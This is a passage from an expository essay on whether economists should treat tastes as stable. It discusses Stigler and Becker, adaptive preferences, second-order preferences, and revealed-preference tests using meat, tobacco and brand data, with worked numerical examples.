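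If all of this failed, an economist could still use Becker's extended utility function. It would count decades in East Germany as personal capital and, for people born in the 1990s, their East German parents as social capital. A West German who had lived an East German life would then have given the same answers as an East German. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln have to assume something very similar, because West Germans are a fair comparison group only if the two populations started out alike. Their findings are therefore a problem for an economist who wants to explain today's differences by today's incomes and transfers, but not for one who includes the past in the utility function.

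The choice of description matters when someone has to decide whether a change was good for people. For example, a German government would have to decide whether to judge a shift toward private pensions by what East Germans wanted in 1997 or by what they will want after living with it for twenty years.

### What the listener gained or lost

The answers can differ widely. When the listener went from one hour of music a week to four, either her skill rose from 1 to 4 or her taste rose from 1 to 2.

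| Description of the change | Week with one hour of music | Week with four hours of music | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her skill rose and her taste stayed the same | 11 | 14 | gain of 3 |
| Her taste rose, and the old taste is the standard | 11 | 10 | loss of 1 |
| Her taste rose, and the new taste is the standard | 13 | 14 | gain of 1 |

In this example an hour of other activity is always worth one unit, so the gain of 3 means that at a skill of 1 she would give up as many as three free hours a week to have a skill of 4. She would then spend four of the remaining seven hours on music and three on other things, and score 11, the same as before.

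Her hours of listening do not show this, though. Suppose that becoming a skilled listener also made her harder to please, so that she got half as much from every possible week. She would still rank the weeks in the same order and still listen for four hours, but her best week would now score 7, and the apparent gain of 3 would become a loss of 4. The stable-tastes account's gain of 3 therefore depends on the assumption that an hour of other activity is worth as much to her after the change as before, which is a natural assumption about someone with a better ear.

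On the taste account, the economist cannot compare 11 with 14. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) writes that utilities under different tastes "are not comparable". The economist has to choose one taste and use it to score both weeks. The three extra hours of music take away 3 units under either taste, but they add 2 under the old taste and 4 under the new one.

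There is something suspicious about these two results. Suppose the listener's taste moves from a to b while her options stay the same. Her listening then goes from a² to b² hours, and a little algebra gives

loss by the old taste = gain by the new taste = (b − a)².

The change is always a loss by her old taste and a gain by her new one, because at each date she picks the week she likes best at that date. If her taste for music fell from 2 to 1, the figures would again be a loss of 1 and a gain of 1. If her skill fell from 4 to 1 instead, the stable-tastes account would show a loss of 3. An economist who relies on the new taste will approve of both a good music teacher and a drug dealer, and so will designers who score an AI system by the tastes its users end up with.

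There are still reasons to prefer one taste to the other. A person deciding whether to take up music can only use her current taste, and if someone else is going to change her, that is also the taste on which she could base an objection beforehand. On the other hand, she will have the new taste when she lives with the results, and few adults think the tastes they had at ten should settle how they spend their evenings.

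### Sour grapes and welcome steps

Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher and social theorist, described a case where the new taste is a poor standard for judging the change. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Judged by his new taste, he has lost nothing. Elster called such tastes adaptive preferences, and he doubted that satisfying them shows that people are doing well, since the lack of grapes made the fox stop wanting them. An economist who followed the stable-tastes rule would say that the fox likes grapes as much as ever and faces a prohibitive price. She would count the loss, which seems right, but could not say that he has stopped minding it.

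Von Weizsäcker uses Elster's term "adaptive preferences" more broadly. His definition covers people who value their present situation more highly, relative to the alternatives, than they would if they were living in one of those alternatives. Someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will prefer Paris even more after moving there. Someone else may prefer whichever of the two cities she currently lives in, and so want to stay there.

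To break this kind of deadlock, von Weizsäcker asks whether she could get from one situation to the other by a series of steps, each an improvement by the tastes she has when she takes it. He assumes that people prefer such a series to standing still, even if they know their tastes will change along the way.

In the music example, suppose the listener's taste each year is the square root of the weekly hours she listened the year before, so that one hour keeps her taste at 1 and four hours keep it at 2. Someone offers her an extra half hour of free time a week if she spends four hours on music and six and a half on other things. By her present taste, the offer scores 10.5 and her current week scores 11, so she turns it down. But she would accept the same change if it were made in three yearly stages.

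| Change in her week (hours of music + other hours) | Her taste at the time | Score of the week she has | Score of the week on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 + 9 to 2 + 8.2 | 1 | 11 | 11.03 |
| from 2 + 8.2 to 3 + 7.4 | 1.41 | 12.2 | 12.30 |
| from 3 + 7.4 to 4 + 6.5 | 1.73 | 13.4 | 13.43 |

No series of welcome steps would take her back, because with tastes that follow this rule, every step she welcomes must raise her total free time, and the new week has 10.5 hours while the old one had 10. The new week is therefore better by von Weizsäcker's test. In the original example both weeks have ten hours, so she cannot get from either one to the other by welcome steps. The test then shows neither a gain nor a loss, a fourth answer besides the three in the earlier table.

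The test also gives a sensible result for the fox. He did not welcome losing the grapes at the time, so his later contentment does not make the loss an improvement.

But it would be useless if a person could welcome every step and end up where she began. Von Weizsäcker ruled this out for an economy with two goods in 1971, but many theorists doubted that the result would extend to more goods, and nobody followed it up. His 2005 paper extended the result to any number of goods. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) states the general result that, when tastes depend on past consumption, a series of welcome steps never leads back to its starting point if and only if preferences are adaptive.

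The proof needs further conditions, including that small changes in goods or tastes do not abruptly reverse a ranking. His 2013 paper shows how the result can fail when there are only three options. A person used to A ranks B first, then A, then C. Once used to B, she ranks C first, then B, then A. Once used to C, she ranks A first, then C, then B. Her preferences are adaptive for every pair of options, yet she willingly moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A.

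The main theorems also assume that a person's tastes depend only on her own past consumption. The 2005 paper sketches an extension that includes other people's influence, and von Weizsäcker discusses imitation and advertising in a later book.

A different worry is that the listener ended up with a week she had refused when it was offered openly. Whoever controls the size and order of the steps can lead her to outcomes she would not have agreed to. Von Weizsäcker sees this as a strength of markets, because entrepreneurs introduce products that most people would have voted against, and people who get used to them agree that they are an improvement. A critic could say that the same process wears down people's resistance little by little. Each step passes the test either way, so the test can't show which description is right.

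### Preferences about preferences

People also have opinions about their own tastes. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that she didn't. Philosophers call this wish a second-order preference because it is a preference about her wants. The economist David George used the idea in *Preference Pollution* (2001) to argue that markets can leave people with desires they would rather not have. A seller profits from the smoker's desire for a cigarette even if she wishes she didn't have it.

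A second-order preference, which is a preference about what tastes to have, could decide between the old and new tastes in the music example. By the listener's old taste, four hours of music are worse than one. But she may always have wished that she loved music, and that wish would give her a reason, independent of either taste, to welcome the change. Someone who came to love slot machines would probably lack such a reason, having never wished to love them.

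Becker could describe the smoker without a second ranking. He could treat her past smoking as personal capital that makes cigarettes attractive and her life worse, so she wishes she had less of it. This explains her regret fairly well, but it treats her craving as a condition she is stuck with, like a bad back. In George's account, she can also disown the craving. Von Weizsäcker's objection to both approaches is that a fixed ranking of tastes brings back fixed preferences one level up. Second-order preferences also seem able to change. A convert to a strict religion may come to disapprove of desires she used to be proud of, and the economist would then have to ask which second-order preferences should count.

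People sometimes adopt a new outlook on purpose. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) model people who choose worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. When a person evaluates a possible future, she gives some weight to her current worldview and some to the one she expects to have. A trait called mindset flexibility sets the weights.

Suppose the listener could decide to become a music lover, and gave weight w to the taste she would then have. Four hours of music score 10 by her present taste and 14 by the later one, so the new life is worth 10 + 4w to her. Staying as she is scores 11, so she changes if w is more than a quarter. Two people with the same income, skill and present taste could therefore choose differently because one is more flexible and gives the later taste more weight. An economist who held taste fixed would not think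 to look for this difference, although she could write flexibility into a larger fixed function once she knew about it. The calculation also puts scores from two tastes on one scale, which von Weizsäcker does not allow. Bernheim and colleagues use the weights to explain what people do, but a person may weigh her two outlooks this way without being right about which life is better for her.

### Whether a changing standard gives any verdict

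An economist might conclude from this that there is no answer. If "better off" means higher in a person's own ranking, and the person has had two rankings, the phrase has two meanings and her preferences do not determine which one to use. On this view, welcome steps and second-order preferences do not avoid the difficulty, because each is a further standard that someone has to defend on other grounds.

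In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel propose a test that makes this position precise. Roughly, one option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They show that, under weak assumptions, these rankings never form a cycle, and that no other test can rank more options without sometimes overruling what people choose. If we count the listener's earlier and later choices equally, the test does not rank her two weeks, because she used to pick one hour of music when she could have had four and now does the reverse.

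The test can still rank two outcomes when both tastes agree, and Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman similarly judged advertising by both tastes. If the listener's four hours of music had come with more than one extra hour of free time, she would have more than seven hours for other things, and the new week would be better than the old one by either taste. Von Weizsäcker's test is easier to pass, since any extra time would be enough if it came in small enough steps.

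Refusing to judge between tastes is hard to keep up outside economics. Parents choose between piano lessons and football for a child who has no settled taste for either, and they try to judge which life would go better. They may judge badly, but their question seems to make sense. Comparing one person before and after a change in tastes also looks no harder than comparing two people with different tastes, which anyone who divides an inheritance or a school budget has to do. Many economists distrust those comparisons too, so the parallel will not persuade them.

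Refusing to compare tastes can also bias a decision. If the main effect of a town council paying for music lessons in schools is that children come to love music, an economist who will not compare tastes can put a figure on the cost of the lessons but not on their benefit.

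## The case that the choice is a convention

The philosophers Till Grüne-Yanoff and Sven Ove Hansson distinguish the ontological claim that preferences do not change from the methodological claim that explanations of behavior are better when they do not rely on changes in preferences. An economist can accept the second claim and reject the first, just as a doctor can always check for infection before blaming stress and still believe that stress makes some people ill. If only the methodological claim holds, "tastes are stable" is a decision about how to describe people, not an empirical finding.

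In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff give four arguments that preferences change. Many successful explanations, including models of habit and imitation, rely on such change. Eating, sexual behavior and much else vary with blood sugar, hormones and age. Most adults remember wanting different things as children. And part of self-restraint is planning to curb one's own appetites, which is hard to understand unless a person's motives can change.

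Stigler and Becker could redescribe most of this evidence in terms of skill and shadow prices, but a biological argument is harder to answer this way. Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change* that heroin acts on the nervous system. If preferences are states of that system, it would be surprising if heavy heroin use, growing up or pregnancy left all the deepest ones unchanged. But drug tolerance is also a change in the nervous system, and Stigler and Becker count it as a loss of euphoric capital. A change in the brain therefore shows a change in taste only if someone can tell which part of the change affects what the person wants.

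Many economists avoid this problem by treating "preference" as shorthand for a pattern of choices. On that view, if two descriptions fit every choice a person would make, no further fact makes either one wrong, and picking between them is purely a convention. Strohmaier and Messerli think preferences are real mental states that cause choices. On their view, one of the two descriptions may be wrong, even if we can never tell which from choices alone.

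### Changing beliefs or changing desires

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) examined how much behavior economists can explain with tastes that are fixed and the same for everyone. He compared three models of how a person revises her preferences. In classical conditioning, only her information changes. In Jeffrey conditioning, her prior beliefs can change too. In generalized conditioning, her fundamental desires can also change.

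Suppose a listener values a concert at 10 if a famous pianist plays and at 2 if a substitute does. She values an evening at home at 5. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the pianist has canceled his rehearsal. If he has, she gives him a 10 percent chance of playing, and otherwise 60 percent. His overall chance of playing is therefore 50 percent, so the concert is worth 6 to her and she plans to go.

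| What changes | Chance that the pianist plays | Value of the concert |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 6 |
| She learns that he canceled the rehearsal | 10% | 2.8 |
| She half-hears a rumor and now thinks it 80 percent likely that he canceled | 20% | 3.6 |
| She cares less for his playing, which is now worth 6 to her | 50% | 4 |

She stays home after any of the three changes, so someone who knows only that she stayed home cannot tell whether she lost confidence in the pianist or lost interest in him.

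Still, the first model is quite restrictive. Before she hears about the rehearsal, she can work out what the concert will be worth to her, on average, afterward. It has a 20 percent chance of being worth 2.8 and an 80 percent chance of being worth 6.8, which averages to 6, its value now. The possible good and bad news balance in advance, so if she can already predict that she will want to go less by next week, new information cannot be the whole explanation. It also cannot explain why someone expects to grow fond of whatever town he moves to.

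An economist can explain a predictable drift in choices while keeping tastes fixed, by assuming either that skill grows or that prior beliefs shift without new evidence, but either assumption needs support. In a passage that Strohmaier and Messerli quote, Bradley warns that the assumptions about beliefs needed to keep tastes fixed "may well be as ad hoc" as the changes of taste they replace.

News can also change what a person wants without giving her a reason to change. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who receives a letter saying that a loved one has died and no longer wants company. The letter contained no information about whether parties are fun. To treat this change as ordinary learning, the economist would have to find some belief about parties that she revised because of the letter.

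### Fixed reasons and changing preferences

*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) lets a person's preferences change but holds fixed her "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of properties. In this model, she forms her preferences by attending to some properties of her options and ignoring others, so her preferences change when she attends to different properties.

One example is a person choosing among cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. She ranks cakes that are both first, then those that are only healthy, then those that are only sweet, then those that are neither. Her choice between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that is not sweet depends on what matters to her at the moment.

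| Properties that matter to her now | Cake she prefers |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | The plain, healthy one |
| Sweetness only | The sweet, unhealthy one |
| Health only | The plain, healthy one |
| Neither | No preference |

A person who has had gallstones may stop choosing food for its richness and start choosing it for her health. Dietrich and List describe this as a change of preference with a stable weighing relation underneath. Becker could call the weighing relation her taste and treat her attention to richness or health as another circumstance that varies. They would agree about which food she picks and why, and differ only over which part of the model to call her taste.

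The fixed part of this model still restricts what she can prefer. Dietrich and List prove that, if the possible sets of salient properties meet a technical condition, one weighing relation can generate all her preferences exactly when two conditions hold. She must be indifferent between options that share all the properties she attends to, and her ranking of two options must not change when she attends to a further property that neither has. For example, if she starts to care whether cakes are gluten-free, and this alone reverses her choice between two cakes that both contain gluten, no fixed weighing relation fits her preferences.

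To apply this test, an observer has to know what the chooser is attending to. Dietrich and List acknowledge that their model could otherwise explain almost anything, but they argue that it makes testable predictions when combined with a hypothesis about which properties can matter to her, which situations bring them to mind, or how she weighs them. For example, if at most three properties can matter at once, she can sort any number of cakes into at most eight ranks. Someone who ranked nine cakes with no ties would refute that version of the model.

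They also argue that economists cannot reduce every such change to new information. They mention a man fighting alcoholism who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the wine would tempt him once he was inside. If his ranking of the options stayed the same and he only learned new facts, he could go in and order water. An economist could keep his tastes fixed by adding that he finds resisting wine unpleasant and stays out to avoid having to do it. This explains his behavior, but only by giving him a more complicated set of wants. Dietrich and List make a similar complaint elsewhere, that keeping preferences fixed in this way makes the theory simpler but its account of the person's mind more complicated.

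### Where the unexplained variation goes

In his 1989 critique "Are All Tastes Constant and Identical?", Tyler Cowen doubted that music's power to relax a listener differs from her taste for it. This doubt leads to the main objection to the stable-tastes rule. Suppose a statistician finds that ticket prices, income and schooling account for 40 percent of the variation in how often people go to concerts. The other 60 percent is equally unexplained whether she calls it "music capital" or "taste". Calling it "music capital" moves it from the utility function to the production function, and she can observe neither.

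The objection predates the paper's publication. In April 1976 the editor of the *American Economic Review*, which later published the paper, wrote to Stigler and Becker about a submission "subtitled 'There's no arguing over differences in the household production functions.'" The sections on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to him to produce refutable hypotheses.

In *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg (1985) similarly called Becker's theory a "rearrangement" of the conventional theory of the consumer because, as Becker accepted, the conventional theory can be derived from it. Rosenberg thought tastes were intractable but indispensable. Economists need them to explain choice, since tastes and expectations together determine what people do, and to judge social arrangements, which have to strike compromises between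 people who want different things. If he is right, economists who stop talking about differences in taste still have to represent them somewhere.

In a more recent dispute, the two sides may differ little except in whether they call the same kind of model a theory of changing tastes or of stable ones. Grüne-Yanoff's *David M. Kreps, Arguing About Tastes* reviews a book in which the economist David Kreps urges his colleagues to study changing tastes. Kreps criticizes Becker for keeping preferences fixed by adding new arguments to the utility function. But Kreps himself writes a person's utility as u(x; i), where x is her situation and i is the identity she has in mind. She may see overtime as loyalty when she thinks of herself as an employee, and as disloyalty to her family when she thinks of herself as a parent. The function u does not change, and identity enters it much as past experience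 enters Becker's extended utility function. Grüne-Yanoff notes that Kreps never really explains how his approach differs from Becker's.

Both descriptions also assume that an observer can separate what people want from what they can do. Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, recalls a comparison that he and Susan Watkins drew from chemistry. Economists treat preferences and opportunities as a mixture, whose ingredients keep their own properties, while in some cultural explanations they are a compound, bonded into something new. In a village where nobody has ever considered limiting family size, it is not clear that couples want many children, or that they want fewer and lack the means. If the compound is the better picture, there may be no answer to whether tastes or circumstances changed, and either convention would impose one.

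### The charge that nothing could refute the rule

Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, gives a short argument that no evidence from choices can refute fixed preferences. Let a person's utility be

U = f(X, E),

where X is what she consumes, E is everything about her surroundings, and the function f never changes. She orders steak on one visit to a restaurant and fish on the next. This looks inconsistent, but she may have seen a report about mad cow disease in between. If there was no report, something else was different, because no two evenings are exactly alike. An economist can always attribute the switch to E.

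Hodgson thinks the theory that people maximize something could be false, so it is not a tautology like "a triangle has three sides." But no observation could show that it is false. He accepts that science can use principles nobody can refute, but he objects that Becker's successful predictions depend on further assumptions and so give little support to the principle itself. Pollak, who described himself as both a critic and a follower of Becker, also thinks the interesting conclusions come from the added assumptions.

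If the heroin theory's prediction about growing use failed, for example, an economist could revise the assumption about euphoric capital and keep tastes fixed. Jacobs also points out that researchers cannot test whether preferences are stable separately from whether people choose rationally, because a surprising series of choices could mean either that preferences changed or that people chose irrationally.

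Ostapiuk bases the charge on the ideas of Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who studied long-running research programs instead of single hypotheses. Each program has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members do not question, and a "protective belt" of others that they adjust when predictions fail. Ostapiuk calls Becker's approach a degenerating program because its core has become tautological.

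Lakatos's own standard, though, allows a program to protect its core, since every program does so. A program degenerates when its adjustments stop leading to new facts. A critic therefore has to examine what Becker's adjustments predicted, as well as show that he could always make them. The research on addiction offers the longest record of this. Ostapiuk concedes that Lakatos's method fits economics imperfectly. Economists have not agreed on what belongs in the core of their programs, and they often lack the experiments needed to test new predictions.

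Whether stable tastes belong in Becker's core is also doubtful. In 1976 he listed them with maximizing behavior and market equilibrium as the heart of his approach. Pollak reports that Becker later stopped treating them as a foundation, and Ostapiuk does not include them in the hard core. If Becker could give up the assumption of stable tastes and keep the rest of his approach, the assumption looks more like a working rule than a law about people.

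### What a research rule can find

The best defense of Stigler and Becker is that stable tastes are a working rule, which people can't refute but can follow to see what they find. Suppose the price of gasoline jumps and drivers hardly cut back. An economist could say that they love driving and stop there. Under the stable-tastes rule she has to keep looking, and she may notice that it takes time to learn the bus routes, find someone to share a car with or move closer to work. She would then expect drivers to cut back more after a year than after a month, and to respond less to a price rise that they believe is temporary. Stigler and Becker gave this kind of explanation for small short-run responses in general.

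Even Strohmaier and Messerli, who think that fundamental preferences do change, share Stigler and Becker's worry about easy answers and advise economists to consider explanations of this kind. Their advice supports using the rule to keep economists from ending the search for an explanation too soon.

The rule that tastes are stable keeps economists from giving up too early on finding an explanation, but a different rule could do the same. Jacobs recalls that Michael and Becker defended stable preferences in 1973 partly because no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form. Jacobs thinks this defense no longer holds, since economists now have models of habit, status, social influence and emotion. They could instead require anyone who claims that tastes changed to state what changed them, how quickly, and what else should follow. This would forbid giving up early just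 as firmly, without deciding in advance what the economist will find.

The defense also depends on a fair count of successes and failures. Economists who look only for explanations based on prices and incomes will find no other kind, and their failed searches rarely get published.

Another objection is that economists who follow the rule stop asking which tastes are worth having. Emmett (2006), in *De gustibus est disputandum*, replied to Stigler and Becker in the style of Frank Knight, the Chicago economist who had taught Stigler and who died five years before their paper came out. The title drops the "non" from the Latin maxim that there is no disputing about tastes. Knight had argued in the 1920s that people chiefly want better wants, not satisfaction of the wants they already have. Two parents who disagree about whether to raise their children in a religion seem to be arguing about what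 to value, not about prices. Economists may reasonably leave that argument to others, but if it changes what the parents want, it also affects what they do, and economists who leave it out will miss a cause of behavior.

### When the choice of description matters

Pollak calls the choice between unobserved differences in taste and in household technology "mere semantics" when the aim is to explain behavior. He adds that the choice can reverse conclusions about whether a policy makes people better off, as it did for the listener whose extra hours of music counted as a gain of 3 or a loss of 1, depending on the choice.

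Pollak's first point holds as long as nothing affects taste or skill separately. The listener now spends four hours a week on music, either because her skill is 4 and her taste is 1 or because her skill is 1 and her taste is 2. If ticket prices rise, an economist can use either description to predict her hours. Some other events would distinguish between the two descriptions.

| Event | Weekly hours if her skill had risen | Weekly hours if her taste had risen |
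|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 4 | 4 |
| A course doubles everyone's skill | 8 | 8 |
| A beginners' course brings anyone with a skill below 2 up to 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Hearing damage reduces everyone's skill to 1 | 1 | 4 |

A town that pays for the beginners' course therefore needs to know which description is true. If it assumes by convention that her tastes are fixed, it will conclude that she has nothing to learn from the course and predict no change in her hours. That prediction could be wrong by four hours a week, even though the same convention gave correct predictions of her response to every past change in price.

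Responsibility depends on the description too. Suppose a casino's customers spend more time at its slot machines each month. Under the stable-tastes rule, they always wanted excitement and now need more play to get it. If the machines have instead given them a new craving, the casino has helped create the demand it profits from. A regulator might treat the two cases very differently, even though the record of play could be the same in both.

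The claim that everyone has the same tastes causes even more trouble here. If tastes are identical, an arsonist differs from his neighbors only in the prices he faces, his income and the capital he has built up, and any of them would have lit the fire in his place. An economist can assume this when studying how arson responds to insurance payouts, but a judge who assumed it at sentencing would be using a convention to decide how much to blame the arsonist.

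## Can data tell a change of taste from a change of circumstances?

Hodgson's argument that nobody can refute fixed preferences works because an economist can always attribute a change in behavior to circumstances that nobody recorded. If she may use only prices and total spending, she may find that no fixed set of tastes explains what people bought. Purchases can therefore contradict the claim that tastes are stable for goods that people buy in shops, and both defenders and critics of the stable-tastes rule have looked for such contradictions.

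### Purchases that no single ranking can explain

Suppose a family spends $10 a week on beef and chicken. At first beef costs $2 a pound and chicken $1, and the family buys 4 pounds of beef and 2 of chicken. Some years later beef costs $1 a pound and chicken $2, and the family buys 2 pounds of beef and 4 of chicken.

| | Cost of 4 lb beef and 2 lb chicken | Cost of 2 lb beef and 4 lb chicken |
|---|---|---|
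| At the early prices | $10 (bought) | $8 |
| At the later prices | $8 (bought the other) | $10 (bought) |

In the early year, the family chose the beef-heavy basket when it could have bought the chicken-heavy one and had $2 left over. In the later year, it chose the chicken-heavy basket when it could have bought the beef-heavy one and had $2 left over. No single ranking puts each basket above the other, so no fixed utility function over beef and chicken fits both choices.

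The family has broken the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who picks one basket when she could afford another should not later pick the other when she could still afford the first. The strong axiom extends this to chains, so she may not reveal a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. If a record of purchases satisfies the strong axiom, some fixed and well-behaved utility function explains every purchase in it.

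An economist can apply this test without assuming any formula for demand. The more common method is to choose a formula, estimate it and see whether the estimates drift over time. But they may drift because the formula was wrong, not because tastes changed.

### Did people lose their taste for beef?

In the 1980s many people in the meat trade believed that health worries had turned consumers against red meat, and used this belief to justify spending on promotion. Chalfant and Alston (1987), in *Accounting for Changes in Tastes*, asked whether tastes had changed at all. They used quarterly Australian figures on five meats from 1967 to 1984, and annual American figures on beef, pork, poultry and fish from 1947 to 1983. For each country they calculated what every period's basket would have cost at every other period's prices, and looked for reversals like the family's.

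They found no contradictions in the American data and two in the Australian data, both tiny. For example, at the prices of one quarter in 1971, the basket that Australians bought three quarters later would have cost 0.007 percent less than the one they actually bought. Lowering the recorded mutton consumption for that quarter by 1 percent removes this contradiction, and leaving mutton out removes both. Chalfant and Alston (1988) published the same conclusion in the *Journal of Political Economy*, that prices and total spending on meat can explain what people in both countries ate.

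Real beef prices had risen and real chicken prices had fallen, so price theory would predict a move from beef to chicken. Pork also fits the health explanation badly, since Australians were eating more of it and Americans about as much as before. The result is stronger than Stigler and Becker needed, because it explains the change by market prices, without skill or shadow prices. Chalfant and Alston concluded that earlier studies had found changes in taste because of the formulas they imposed on demand. The same doubt applies to Combris's *Changements structurels*, which estimated demand functions for French households from 1949 to 1988 and reported clear evidence that tastes had changed.

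Passing the test, however, means only that some fixed ranking fits the purchases. Suppose the family's budget had doubled to $20 by the later year, and it bought 4 pounds of beef and 8 of chicken. This is as large a swing toward chicken as before. But at the early prices this basket costs $16, which the family could not have afforded on $10, so we can't tell from its early choice how it ranked the two baskets, and there is no reversal. An economist can therefore say that the family always wanted to eat more chicken when it got richer.

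Growing incomes therefore hide changes in taste. A reversal can appear only between two periods when people could have afforded the later basket in the earlier period. This was true of 1,088 of 2,556 pairs of quarters in the Australian data, but of only 73 of 666 pairs of years in the longer American series. Chalfant and Alston tried to correct for this by scaling down the quantities in years of high spending, as if people spent each extra dollar on the same mix of meats. The adjusted data still passed the test. They acknowledged that the adjustment brings back an assumption about the form of demand, but they thought this assumption was easier to judge than a complete formula.

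A price change can hide a change in taste, just as more spending power can. If chicken gets cheaper and people also come to like it more, both changes increase purchases, and no reversal appears. Someone using the test would then attribute the whole increase to the lower price.

### Why a failed test does not refute Stigler and Becker

The family that reversed its choice has no fixed ranking of beef and chicken. It may still have a fixed ranking of the dinners it makes from them, and the stable-tastes rule concerns only the dinners. Let B and C be pounds of beef and chicken, and let k measure how much the family gets out of a pound of chicken. Suppose its utility is

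√B + √(k·C).

The family's best choice is the early basket if k is 1/8 and the later basket if k is 8. One function explains both baskets, and the only change is that the family has become better at cooking chicken.

By this formula, though, it has become 64 times better, and a cookbook is unlikely to produce that much improvement. The figure depends on how readily the family replaces one meat with the other. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of 2, meaning that a 1 percent change in the price ratio changes the ratio of the two purchases by 2 percent. If the elasticity is 3, the family needs to become only 16 times better. A failed test can therefore count against stable tastes only if there are independent grounds for saying how much k could have grown.

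### How much taste change does the fall in smoking need?

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, started from a good for which almost everyone suspects a change in taste, and asked how small a change would fit the data. They gave each consumer the utility function

v(all goods) + αₜ × tobacco,

where v never changes and αₜ, the taste for tobacco in period t, may move up or down.

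As in Redding and Weinstein's model, a change in taste works like a change in price. Adams and colleagues call the price that would have had the same effect the virtual price. It equals the actual price minus αₜ/λₜ, where λₜ is the utility of a little more money. In the meat example, the family with its early tastes would have bought the later basket if chicken had cost 25 cents a pound instead of the actual $2. The $1.75 gap may be extra liking for chicken, or it may be an unrecorded fall in the cost of a good chicken dinner.

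They also proved that an economist who may change the taste for just one good can fit any record of purchases, provided that people consume a different amount of that good in every period. This makes Stigler and Becker's complaint about endless degrees of freedom exact. But the result follows closely from a 1988 theorem by the economist Hal Varian, which showed that if nobody observes the price of one good, almost any record of purchases is consistent with fixed tastes. Nobody observes shadow prices, so an economist who may choose one shadow price freely has as much freedom as a rival who may choose one taste.

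Some change in taste could always explain the data, so Adams and colleagues looked for the smallest one that would. They used British spending surveys from every second year between 1980 and 2000 to follow the cohort aged 25 to 35 in 1980, split into those who had left school by 15 and those who had stayed longer. Each survey questioned different households, so the researchers compared people at the same rank of tobacco spending, and called three ranks light, moderate and heavy smokers. This assumes that smokers within an education group kept the same rank over time, so that a change in taste never moved one past another.

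They estimated what each group would have bought if, in every period, it had just enough money to repeat its previous purchases at the new prices, so that rising incomes could not hide a reversal. On these budgets, moderate smokers' estimated spending on tobacco fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percent of the total among early school leavers, and from 3.6 to 0.6 percent among the better educated.

Tobacco had become much more expensive relative to other goods, which would lead someone with fixed tastes to smoke less. But the price did not explain the whole fall for any of the six groups. Tastes must also have moved against tobacco, and further among the better educated, though the difference between the two education groups was clear only for light and moderate smokers. The sizes of these taste changes need careful interpretation because all six groups share one function v, so a group's estimated gap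 between actual and virtual price also includes how its tastes differed from those of the reference group at the start.

This may not reflect a change in tastes, because people also learned more about smoking over the same years. In surveys that Adams and colleagues cite, the share who said that smoking causes heart disease rose from about a quarter in 1984 to about four fifths in 1996, and the gap between the better and the less educated roughly doubled. A smoker who learns that each pack damages her heart faces a higher shadow price, even if her taste for tobacco stays the same. Stigler and Becker would attribute most of the estimated change to information. Adams and colleagues come close to agreeing when they describe a health campaign as a "taste-tax", since it reduces purchases just as a tax would. They thought the survey figures suggested a link between what people learned and what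 they bought, but they did not test it.

The tobacco study shows that market prices alone were not enough to explain the change in tobacco consumption. It leaves open whether the other cause was a change in tastes, beliefs or something else, because each would raise the virtual price in the same way.

### Brands that people carry with them

People who move house offer a cleaner comparison, because a newcomer and her neighbor shop in the same stores. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) combined records of American households' supermarket purchases with a survey of where they had lived. When someone moves from a state where one brand of coffee sells best to a state where another does, the researchers can see how quickly her purchases come to resemble the locals'.

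About 60 percent of the gap closes at once. The rest closes so slowly that half of it remains after 20 years. Suppose a brand has 60 percent of the coffee market in the state she left and 30 percent in her new state. On average, newcomers like her would give it about 42 percent of their coffee purchases soon after the move and about 36 percent 20 years later.

The immediate jump must come from what changed when she moved, such as prices, advertising and what the shops stock, and the remaining gap from something she brought with her. Ignorance of the local brand could explain a slow start, but a coffee buyer would probably learn about it well within 20 years. Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute 40 percent of the geographic variation in market shares to brand preferences that people formed through past experience.

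They can also call the remainder capital, although the paper's title refers to preferences that evolve. In their model, each consumer has a stock of capital for each brand, which grows with her purchases and wears away slowly. This stock enters a utility function that is the same for everyone, which is Becker's extended utility function applied to groceries.

The capital model still has a testable implication. Suppose two people each moved to a new state 20 years ago, one at age 5 and the other at 45. Under the model, the purchases of the one who moved at 45 should look less like her neighbors', because she had far longer to build up a stock of the old brands. An economist who claimed only that tastes differ between states would have no reason to expect this. But one who claimed that tastes themselves form through use, and fade at the same rate as the stock, would expect the same result.

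### Does she enjoy practicing, or is she investing?

The analysis so far has treated each purchase separately. When people think ahead, an observer also has to work out how much they value an action itself and how much they value what it leads to. Econometricians have studied this problem since the 1980s with dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people making a series of choices with the future in mind. Computer scientists took it up around 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers that person's reward function. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard versions in the two fields are the same model under different names.

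A pianist decides each week whether to practice. Practicing makes her skilled for the next week only. She values a benefit next week at 0.9 of the same benefit this week. One observer thinks she simply enjoys practicing, which is worth 1 to her. Another thinks that practicing is a chore worth −8 to her, and that each week of being skilled is worth 10.

| | She enjoys practicing | She is investing in skill |
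|---|---|---|
| Reward for practicing when unskilled | 1 | −8 |
| Reward for resting when unskilled | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for practicing when skilled | 1 | 2 |
| Reward for resting when skilled | 0 | 10 |
| Chance that she practices | 73% | 73% |
| The same, if someone pays her 1 for each practice | 88% | 88% |
| The same, if practice stops building skill | 73% | 0.03% |
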